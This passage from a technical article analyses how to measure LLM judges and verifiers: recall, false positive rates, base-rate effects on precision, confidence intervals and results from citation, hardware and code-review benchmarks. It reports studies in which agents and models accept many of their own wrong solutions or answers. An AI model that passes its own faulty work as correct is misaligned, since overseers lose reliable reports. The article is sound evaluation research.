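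Dong concludes that clean items must be clean "by the auditor's standard", meaning that they must satisfy everything the referee is told to check, including details the tester considers unimportant. In a separate test on scientific code, the task description covered a whole research problem, but each program solved only one step. The referee flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to describe only the step, the referee flagged 36.0% of the same programs. It also caught fewer of the incorrect programs, with recall falling from 87.7% to 72.8%, so the new wording did not only remove unfair flags.

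Some of the remaining 36.0% may still be valid flags. Dong read a sample of 20 and found that some pointed to contradictions within the benchmark's instructions. An AI agent designed and ran these studies under Dong's direction, and models made all the ratings, so human reviewers might classify some flags differently.

Running the code can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's opinion. In the test on short Python programs, Dong took 20 flagged programs that had passed all their tests and ran them on the inputs mentioned in the flags. Two programs gave a different output from the reference solution, which supports their flags. Nine matched the reference on every input tried, and for the other nine the flags gave no usable input.

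### Does a flag have to name the real error?

If a referee flags a faulty module but cites a fault that doesn't exist, its verdict is right by luck. Whether this counts as a catch depends on how the flag is used. The reason doesn't matter if a program discards every flagged answer, but if an engineer has to repair the module, a wrong reason can waste their time and leave the real fault in place.

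The explanation audit in *RTLReviewBench* shows how much the choice can matter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each of the 1,309 explanations as naming the real defect, describing one that didn't exist or being too vague to tell. They were given the specification, both modules and the simulation output, but not the reviewer's identity. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements.

The stricter rule changed little for strong reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 99.1% under either rule. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but named the real defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they cited valid syntax as the defect and never mentioned the reset.

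The audit has weaknesses. The two auditors agreed on 93% of explanations, but most explanations were good, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each auditor also rated explanations from its own company's models more favorably, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A human checked the 50 explanations the auditors had labelled false and confirmed that 48 were false. Nobody systematically checked the much larger group the auditors had accepted, so the reported share of explanations that named the real defect, 94%, could be too high.

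On clean items there is no real error to name, but the tester still has to decide which complaints count. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* asks the referee to choose a reason from a list, such as "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error". Its main score counts only the first two as false alarms, and the paper reports the number of items with any complaint separately. With both texts and no record of replacements, the models gave these results on the 48 controls:

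| Model | Flagged as replaced or not yet published | Flagged for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 10 |

Gemini's false positive rate is 0% under one rule and 46% under the other. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the question format caused the extra complaints, since each question gives the old document's title while the answer cites a document with a different number and sometimes a different title.

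The narrow count is right for a system that acts only on the reasons "replaced" and "not yet published". If a person will read every complaint, the wider count is more realistic. The tester should choose the rule before looking at the results. It would be misleading to count any complaint about a wrong answer as a catch while ignoring most complaints about correct ones.

### How many clean items are enough?

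If a referee's true FPR is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent clean items is (1 − f)ⁿ. A referee with an FPR of 5% would raise no false alarms on 48 clean items about 9% of the time, so a perfect result on 48 items does not rule out an FPR of 5%.

A 95% confidence interval shows which values of the FPR are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions. When there are no false alarms, its upper end is:

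upper limit = z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For 48 items this is 3.84 / 51.84, or 7.4%, which is the upper limit given earlier for DeepSeek V4 Flash's perfect score on clean backtests.

That uncertainty has a large effect on precision when wrong answers are rare. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 answers include 20 wrong ones and 980 correct ones. Suppose the referee catches all 20. The test result is compatible with a true FPR of zero, in which case every flag is right. It is also compatible with an FPR of 7.4%, in which case the referee also flags about 73 correct answers and only 20 of its 93 flags, or about 22%, are right.

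| Clean items, no false alarms | Highest FPR in the 95% Wilson interval | Precision at that FPR (2% base rate, full recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | 11% |
| 48 | 7.4% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 381 | 1.0% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 84% |

Testers often say that about 300 clean items without a false alarm are enough to put the FPR below 1%. That figure comes from the rule of three. If we set the chance of seeing no false alarms in n clean items at 5% and solve for the FPR, we get approximately 3/n, which is 1% for 300 items. This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The Wilson interval in the table is stricter because it is two-sided, and it needs 381 items.

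Published papers use different intervals, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses. *Eval-Pair Matrix* uses the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about 12% for 0 of 25 cases. *RTLReviewBench* uses an exact two-sided interval, which gives an upper limit of 3.2% for 0 of 114, compared with 2.6% under the rule of three.

A single false alarm in 300 items makes the target harder to reach, because it raises the upper end of the Wilson interval from 1.3% to 1.9%. Even a good referee, with a true FPR of 0.5%, has only about a 15% chance of getting through 381 clean items without a false alarm. A tester who expects the true rate to be close to the limit therefore needs many more than 381 items.

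When false alarms are more common, the aim is usually to measure the FPR rather than to show that it is below some limit. Measuring an FPR of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 clean items.

### Repeated and related items

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Running the referee three times on each of 48 items produces 144 verdicts, but not 144 independent ones, because a referee that gets an item wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

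We can estimate how much the repeats are worth. With k items, m verdicts on each and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same item, the effective number of items is:

effective number = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

For 48 items with three verdicts each and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 144 / 2.6, or about 55, so the two extra runs add the equivalent of seven items. Correlations this high are plausible. *RTLReviewBench* ran three commercial models five times on each module, and 93% to 94% of the modules got the same verdict every time.

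Different referees judging the same answer create the same problem. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, three judges reviewed 14 answers that ignored the altered passage and gave the original fact. They flagged none of these in 42 verdicts, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1%. If we instead treat the 14 answers as the independent items, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 21%.

The comparison of natural and planted errors in hardware also has this weakness. Its 504 verdicts on each kind of error come from 42 designs, but the published significance test treats every pair of verdicts as independent and so overstates the evidence.

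Items can also be related because they come from the same source. Dong built 140 clean datasets from four scientific tables, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged four of the datasets. All four flags were requests for fuller column descriptions on the same table's information card. The FPR of 2.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often the referee would flag clean datasets built from a fifth table.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a result that depended on counting repeated runs as independent. Kwon compared versions of an AI code-review system on eight programs with planted defects, running each version three times per program. A version that reviewed the code once found the planted defect in 14 of 24 runs, and a version that reviewed it twice found it in 22. Fisher's exact test, which treated each version's 24 runs as independent, gave a p-value of 0.017. This is below the usual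 threshold of 0.05, so Kwon could have published the difference as a significant improvement.

The runs were far from independent. Kwon tested three versions of the system and an outside tool on the eight programs, and in 21 of the 32 combinations, either all three runs found the defect or none did. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the program as the unit. The two-pass version did better on five programs and the versions tied on three. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the five, and the chance of the same version doing better on all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the threshold. In a second comparison, between another two-pass version and the outside tool, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

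Other records from the same runs also cast doubt on the improvement. The successful two-pass version had already found the defect in 20 of 24 runs after its first pass, although the stored prompts for that pass were identical to those of the one-pass version. The second pass found it in only two more runs, so most of the difference between 14 and 22 was present before that pass began. Kwon did not verify that the model versions and settings were the same, so the cause is unknown.

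More runs on the same programs would not have solved the problem. At least six programs have to differ before this test can give a p-value below 0.05, even if every difference points the same way. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 programs would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, depending on how often the better version wins. Eight programs are too few for the corrected analysis to show whether a second pass helps. Kwon was measuring recall on planted defects, but the same reasoning applies to false alarms on clean items.

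The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use each source item once, as the hardware benchmark did by keeping one pair per design. If related items are unavoidable, the tester can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups, such as all the programs written for one problem. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, is least reliable when the FPR is low. In simulations based on 143 problems, Dong found that when the true rate was 3%, a nominal 95% interval contained it only about 89% of the time. If the sample has no false alarms, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson formula, with n set to the number of independent groups, is safer in that case.

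## How many of a deployed referee's flags are right?

We can calculate a referee's precision in use from its recall, its FPR and the base rate. Suppose the referee checks N answers, of which a share b is wrong. With recall R, it flags bRN of the bN wrong answers. With false-positive rate F, it also flags (1 − b)FN of the (1 − b)N correct ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

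precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The relationship is simpler in odds. The odds that an answer is wrong are the chance that it is wrong divided by the chance that it is correct, so a base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the flags on wrong answers by the flags on correct ones gives:

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = b / (1 − b) × R / F

A flag therefore multiplies the odds by R/F. For a referee with 90% recall and a 10% FPR, this ratio is 9. At a base rate of 20%, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so 9 of every 13 flags are right, or 69%. For every 1,000 answers, the same referee gives these results:

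| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

A test with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers would show the 90% precision in the top row. If only 2% of answers are wrong in deployment, about five in six of the same referee's flags will be false alarms. Testers need many wrong answers to measure recall, but the precision they observe applies only to the test's mix. They should report R and F and calculate precision for the base rate they expect in deployment.

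We can also turn the formula around to find the highest FPR that allows a precision of P:

F = R × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

If 2% of answers are wrong and the referee flags 90% of them, its false positive rate must be about 1.8% or less for at least half its flags to be right, and about 0.2% or less for at least 90% to be right. By the Wilson formula, a tester would need 206 independent clean items with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 1.8%, and about 1,880 to show that it is below 0.2%.

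At a 2% base rate, better recall can't make up for a high FPR. If the referee in the table caught every wrong answer, its precision would rise only from 15.5% to 16.9%. Halving its FPR to 5% instead would raise precision to 26.9%. Recall is already 90%, so it can rise by at most a ninth, while the FPR can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### When the answering model improves

Suppose developers replace a model that gets 20% of its answers wrong with one that gets 5% wrong, and keep the same referee. For every 1,000 answers, the referee's correct flags fall from 180 to 45. Its false alarms rise from 80 to 95, because there are now more correct answers to flag by mistake. Precision falls from 69% to 32%. The people reading the flags would probably conclude that the referee had got worse, even though its recall and FPR have not changed.

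The better model's remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of systems that check citations, included references that ChatGPT had written using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Walters and Wilder had checked these by hand in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 94% of the false references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, whose errors were more often real papers with the wrong authors.

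Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, looks up references in databases. Its recall fell from 99% on GPT-3.5's references to 84% on GPT-4's, and its false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 7.8%. If we use each model's fabrication rate as the base rate, the program's precision falls from 96% to 70%. GPT-4's lower fabrication rate alone would have reduced it to 80%, and the changes in recall and false positive rate account for the rest. These precision figures are rough, because the program's recall includes real works cited with wrong details, which the fabrication rates leave out.

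### What an unflagged answer is worth

The same reasoning applies to answers that the referee passes. It passes a share 1 − R of the wrong answers and 1 − F of the correct ones, so:

odds that an unflagged answer is wrong = b / (1 − b) × (1 − R) / (1 − F)

For the referee in the table, the last factor is 0.1/0.9, so a pass divides the odds of error by 9. At a 2% base rate, 99.8% of unflagged answers are correct, but 98% of all answers were already correct before the referee read them. The referee reduces the number of wrong answers that get through from 20 per 1,000 to 2.

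When wrong answers are rare, most flags are false alarms, but unflagged answers are almost always right. When half the answers are wrong, 90% of flags are right, but one in ten unflagged answers is wrong. A team that publishes unflagged answers without further checks should therefore look at the last column of the table rather than at precision.

### Citation checkers at a 2% base rate

Language models sometimes invent references, and several conferences now screen papers for them. *HALLMARK* tests reference checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries. The 1,036 valid entries come mostly from papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues confirmed that each title appeared in at least two databases and that the authors matched the venue. The 1,490 false entries cover 14 types of error, including invented papers, real papers credited to the wrong authors,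 and titles with a word or two changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real ones, and only 108 come from documented cases.

The main comparison tests 12 language models without database access, and one simple program that only checks whether an entry's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, exists, on 606 false and 513 valid entries. The models could answer "uncertain" and did so for at most about 3% of entries. The rates exclude those answers. The results below date from May 2026, except those for the two Claude models, which date from September. The last column and GPT-5.4's precision were calculated with the formulas above.

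| Checker | Recall | FPR | R/F | Precision at 2% base rate | Unflagged references that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 9.3% | 1.1% |
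| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 3.4 | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 2.6% | 0.6% |

About 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags were right on the test, where 54% of entries are false, but only 10.7% would be right at a 2% base rate. At that base rate, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the 13 checkers, would raise about five false alarms for every false reference it found, and it would miss more than half of the false references. The DOI lookup has the lowest FPR but ranks fourth in precision, because precision depends on R/F and the lookup finds few of the false references.

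Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same recall, but Sonnet's flags are four times as likely to be right. The references Sonnet passes are also more likely to be correct. About one in 490 would be false, compared with one in 165 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which passes only 30% of the correct references.

Kim and colleagues' own program would reach 24.8% precision at this base rate, but they developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound. The same caution applies to the FPR of about 4% for a two-stage check built on that program.

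Newer models may do better, but the evidence is limited. Some reasoning models ran out of output space before giving a verdict, so Kim and colleagues tested three of them separately on 100 entries, with varying output limits. With the largest limit, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each caught 64% of the false entries and raised no false alarms. But the sample had only 30 valid entries, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate reaches 11.4%. At a 2% base rate, that interval is compatible with any precision from about 10% to 100%.

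### Is 2% the right base rate?

The 2% is an assumption, and the true rate may be much lower. Published counts usually give the share of papers with a false reference, while the formula uses the share of references that are false. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and reported a confirmed false citation in 50 of them. If every paper had 50 references and each affected paper had one false one, the base rate would be 50 in 15,000, or 0.3%. The rate would reach 2% if each affected paper had six false references.

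At a base rate of 0.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be about 3%. The checkers would stay in the same order, because changing the base rate multiplies the odds that a flag is right by the same factor for every checker. A benchmark can therefore rank checkers by precision without the base rate, provided that recall and FPR carry over to real use, but judging whether any of them is precise enough to be useful requires the base rate.

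The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of references in a paper. If a checker has an FPR of 5% per reference and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a paper with 50 correct references is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. To keep that chance below 5%, the checker would need an FPR of about 0.1% per reference.

The false positive rate varies by conference. Kim and colleagues found that the average FPR across 18 checkers was 44% for papers from the ICML conference and 9% for papers from CVPR. All the CVPR entries have a DOI but none of the valid ICML entries do, so the checkers seem to have treated incomplete records as suspicious. If the base rate and recall were the same at both conferences, the precision of flags on ICML papers would be much lower than the overall figure.

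### References newer than the model's training data

A model without database access can only compare a reference with what it learned in training. If the paper is too recent, the model may mistake an unfamiliar title for an invented one. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 valid entries for papers from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 false ones. Precision in this table is for a 2% base rate, calculated from their recall and FPR:

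| Model | FPR, 2021–2023 papers | FPR, 2024–2025 papers | Precision, 2021–2023 | Precision, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% | 7.9% | 2.5% |

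The Claude results here come from the May run, in which both models flagged fewer references than in September. Llama 4 Maverick's recall rose from 61% to 94% on the newer papers, but only because it flagged almost everything.

More recent training data helps only partly. OpenAI gives a training cutoff of September 2024 for the GPT-5 family, which includes GPT-5.1, and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. On valid papers from 2025, the false positive rate was 99.3% for GPT-5.1 and 56.8% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still flagged 28% of papers from 2024, all of which predate its cutoff.

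The two Claude models may have held steady because they had seen the newer papers in training. To check, Kim and colleagues gave each model 150 titles and asked for the authors. Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the valid papers whose authors it couldn't name, so memory of the authors explains only part of its low FPR. But on still newer references, valid biomedical entries dated 2026, all 11 models tested, including both Claude models, had an FPR of at least 94.8%. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as a reason, for example by objecting that 2026 was in the future.

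This is a serious problem for a conference, because new papers cite recent work. A checker's FPR on older references is weak evidence of its FPR on recent ones.

### What counts as a false citation?

Four of the 14 error types in *HALLMARK* involve real works cited inaccurately. The entry may give the wrong conference, present a preprint as a published paper, leave out some authors, or cite a preprint with the wrong venue and year. A reader could still find the work, so if the aim is to catch invented references, a flag on one of these entries is arguably a false alarm.

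Suppose a bibliography database contains 1,000 references, of which 15 are invented and 5 are real works with the wrong venue. A checker flags all 20 and 40 correct ones. Its precision is 20 of 60, or 33%, if wrong venues count as false citations, and 15 of 60, or 25%, if they don't. The narrower definition also lowers the base rate and raises the FPR, although the checker's flags are the same.

The effect differs between checkers, so it can change their ranking. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 configurations on a second set of entries, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the outcome table and equals 1 for a perfect checker. Under the original definition, the two-stage check scored 0.941 and bibtex-updater 0.738. When flags on the four disputed types counted as false alarms, bibtex-updater ranked first with 0.688, and the two-stage check fell to 0.668.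 The two-stage check had flagged 99% of the disputed entries and bibtex-updater 60%. Claude Opus 4.7 also moved just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had flagged more of the disputed entries. Of the 20 configurations, 16 changed rank.

Conferences also define hallucinated references differently. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and they exclude wrong venues and swapped author lists. ICLR (2026) also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The same checker would therefore have different precision on identical papers at the two conferences.

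### ICLR 2026's reference check

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. Its automated system extracted the references from submissions and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. In their retrospective, the program chairs wrote that the system had a "significant false positive rate". As an example, they said it would flag a genuine reference to a paper with a non-English title if the authors had translated the title into English. The translated title might not match any record.

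ICLR had people check the system's flags before it rejected papers over them. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of submissions, checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references without further review and gave authors a way to appeal. In an earlier policy post, ICLR had also promised to act on the results of software that detects AI-written text only after a human check, citing the risk of false positives.

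The retrospective gives no number for the false positives and doesn't define the rate. The chairs may have meant the share of correct references that the system flagged, or the share of flags that were wrong. These can be very different when few references are wrong. We also can't estimate the false positives from the 779 submissions that ICLR rejected without review, because that total includes every kind of procedural and content violation.

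At 50 references per paper, the submissions would contain about 976,000 references. Even an FPR of 1% would produce nearly 10,000 false flags for people to check.

The organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, also had human experts review every citation flagged by an automated system before taking action. They found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature. They did not report how many flags the experts dismissed or how many false references the system missed, so its precision and recall are unknown.

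## Do referee models accept too much or reject too much?

Some studies find that referees accept most wrong answers, and others find that they flag a large share of correct ones. The same referee can have both low recall (it accepts too many wrong answers) and a high false positive rate (it rejects too many correct ones).

### Evidence that referees accept too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models as judges of programming feedback. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students to help the students fix them. All 14 models then judged whether the comments were valid. Human experts had checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they made wrong suggestions or referred to code that wasn't there.

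Most of the judges wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of the valid comments (their FPR), but they also typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (their recall). Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest recall, 53.5%, and the highest FPR, 16.2%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal how many invalid comments a judge misses, because a judge that accepted every comment would have been right 92.5% of the time.

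Even a referee that accepts too many wrong answers can raise mostly false alarms. If 7.5% of answers are wrong, a judge that catches 25% of them and flags 4% of correct answers would have a precision of about 34%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be about 21%. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. An agent usually checks its work before finishing, for example by running a test it wrote. For each attempt, the researchers found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution. They recreated the computer's state at that point, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the conclusion of the agent's own check.

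Ten agents caught an average of 61.4% of their own wrong solutions, with recall ranging from 48.9% to 71.5%. They accepted an average of 90.25% of their correct solutions. The other 9.75% includes some checks that gave no usable result, so the false positive rate is at most 9.75%.

When an agent reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. Both figures depend heavily on the share of solutions that were wrong, which the published rates imply was about two-thirds. If only 5% were wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 25%, and about 98% of the solutions that passed would be correct. Language models located the first complete solutions and classified the checks, so their mistakes could also affect these rates.

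Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers. One of their examples is the language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500. Its published error rates, 33.6% and 16.2%, are shares of all 500 answers, so they make the verifier look better than it was.

We can work out limits from the counts. The verifier accepted 168 wrong answers, so at most 332 of the 500 were correct. It rejected 81 correct answers, so its FPR was at least 81/332, or 24.4%. By the same reasoning, at most 419 answers were wrong, and it flagged at most 251 of them, so its recall was at most 59.9%. If W answers were wrong, recall minus FPR is:

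J = 1 − 168/W − 81/(500 − W)

J is at most about 0.04 for any value of W. The verifier could barely tell wrong answers from correct ones, so this result is much stronger evidence of poor discrimination than of a tendency to accept too much.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the judge read the stronger model's defence of its answer. In the debate version, the judge also read arguments from a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's recall by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of the five model pairs and left its FPR roughly unchanged. The other two pairs showed no significant improvement.

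These judges had been accepting some wrong answers that they could reject with help. But Claude Opus 4.5, one of the judges that improved, tended to reject too much when it saw no arguments. Judges are also more likely to agree with an answer when they read a defence of it, so they probably accepted more answers in the baseline than a referee reading the answer alone would.

### Evidence that referees reject too much

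In Panda's test on company accounts, seven of the 14 runs flagged every clean set of statements. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 45 of 48 clean backtests when its prompt gave no list of flaws. *RTLReviewBench* gives the most detailed evidence of false positives. Each of its 12 reviewers judged 114 faulty hardware modules and 114 correct ones. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the precision each reviewer would have if 5% of modules were faulty.

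| Reviewer | Recall | FPR | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 97.4% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 11.4% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 14.9% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 15.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 15% |
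| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 38.6% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% | 53.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 8% |

Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. All 12 together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Rejecting too much was common in this test but not universal. Even for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the lowest false positive rate, the 95% Wilson interval extends to 6.2%.

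The paper identifies three recurring causes of false alarms. The first is that reviewers misapplied a rule of the Verilog language. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that shifting a 4-bit number to the left would cut off its upper bits. Verilog takes the width of this calculation from its destination, which was 8 bits wide, so no bits were lost. The second is that reviewers cited requirements for timing, resets or coding conventions that weren't in the specification. The third is that they rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, as errors.

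Of 86 false alarms from five of the reviewers, 38 involved mistakes about bit widths, state encoding and similar technical details, 30 involved timing and reset requirements, and 15 involved objections to language constructs. In the other three, the reviewer's explanation contradicted its verdict. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of the 86, so these counts mostly describe that model.

Over-rejection also occurs in software. According to *RTLReviewBench*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that language models systematically reject correct Python code, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse.

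### The same model can lean either way

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were tested in both the Python feedback study and the hardware study. Among the feedback judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall (53.5%) and the highest FPR (16.2%), so neither GPT model can have exceeded those values. As hardware reviewers, GPT-4.1 had 98.2% recall and a 58.8% FPR, and GPT-4.1 mini had 97.4% recall and a 53.5% FPR. A model's lean towards acceptance or rejection is therefore not fixed.

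Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, gives separate measures of a referee's discrimination and its criterion. It assumes that the referee has an internal impression of how suspicious each answer is, with a normal distribution for correct answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The referee flags any answer above some level of suspicion. If z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then:

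d′ = z(recall) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(FPR)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is 0 for a referee that flags at random. The second, c, measures the criterion and is positive if the referee tends not to flag answers and negative if it tends to flag them.

Gemma 3 27B also leaned toward accepting answers on one task and toward rejecting them on another. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the model answered questions and then judged whether its own answers were correct. The tasks were a set of 7,227 trivia questions and MNLI, in which the model decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI analysis covers only the "neither" cases, called neutral, because the model almost always approved its answers on the other two types.

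The table compares these results with some from the other studies. Kumaran and colleagues published d′ and c for Gemma 3 27B, but c has the opposite sign here because they count acceptance as positive. The other values come from the formulas.

| Referee and task | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, own trivia answers | 32% | 2% | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| Ten terminal agents, own solutions | 61.4% | 9.75% | 1.59 | 0.50 |
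| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python feedback | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.92 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B, own answers on neutral MNLI items | 66.1% | 45.3% | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4, hardware | 96.5% | 28.9% | 2.37 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1, hardware | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.89 | −1.16 |

GPT-4.1 rejected most of the correct hardware modules, but it discriminated better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python feedback. Its main problem was a criterion that made it flag too readily. By contrast, Gemma's criterion on MNLI was nearly neutral, and it made many errors of both kinds. Small differences in this table are weak evidence because the tasks differ and the calculations assume normal distributions.

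Part of the contrast could also arise because the judges in the feedback study evaluated criticisms of programs that were all faulty. A model that readily finds fault with code would tend to agree with those criticisms, which would lower its recall in that study. The same model would raise a false alarm when shown a correct hardware module. The same tendency could therefore look like acceptance in one study and rejection in the other, but neither study tested this.

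### Looking for faults or confirming an answer

A referee told to find faults will probably flag more answers than one asked to confirm that an answer is right. Comparisons between studies fit this idea. The models in *RPCBench* were asked to make recommendations and objected to fewer than 1% of valid requests, while many models checking company accounts or hardware raised false alarms on most correct items. But those studies also differ in their models, tasks and error types, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

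The best controlled evidence is the small role experiment by Ulesov and colleagues, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash raised a few more false alarms when the prompt gave it a more suspicious role. The debate study was also controlled, but it changed the arguments the judge read, not the judge's instruction.

All 12 hardware reviewers received the same prompt, so the instruction can't explain why their false positive rates differed so much. They were asked whether the module was consistent with its specification, and warned not to assume that valid syntax meant correct behaviour. The reviewers with higher false positive rates wrote shorter responses. The five with the highest rates, from 28.9% to 58.8%, all had a median response of fewer than 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) when they were right. For the other seven, the median was at least 383 tokens and the false positive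 rate at most 15.8%. This is only a correlation across 12 models, and those with longer responses may be better at hardware for other reasons.

### Own answers and other models' answers

A model might be less likely to flag its own answers than another model's. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 1,929 trivia questions and wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions. They labeled Gemma's answers "Your answer" and GPT-4o's "The candidate's answer".

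| Wrong answer shown to Gemma 3 27B | Accepted | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 41% |
| Plausible substitute | 31% | 69% |
| Related but clearly wrong substitute | 11% | 89% |
| Unrelated substitute | 2% | 98% |

The model missed almost twice as many of its own errors as plausible substitutes, possibly because it didn't know the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong. Its own errors came only from those questions, while the substitutes covered all 1,929 questions, most of which it could probably answer. When it replaced a substitute with a new answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own wrong answers in the main experiment.

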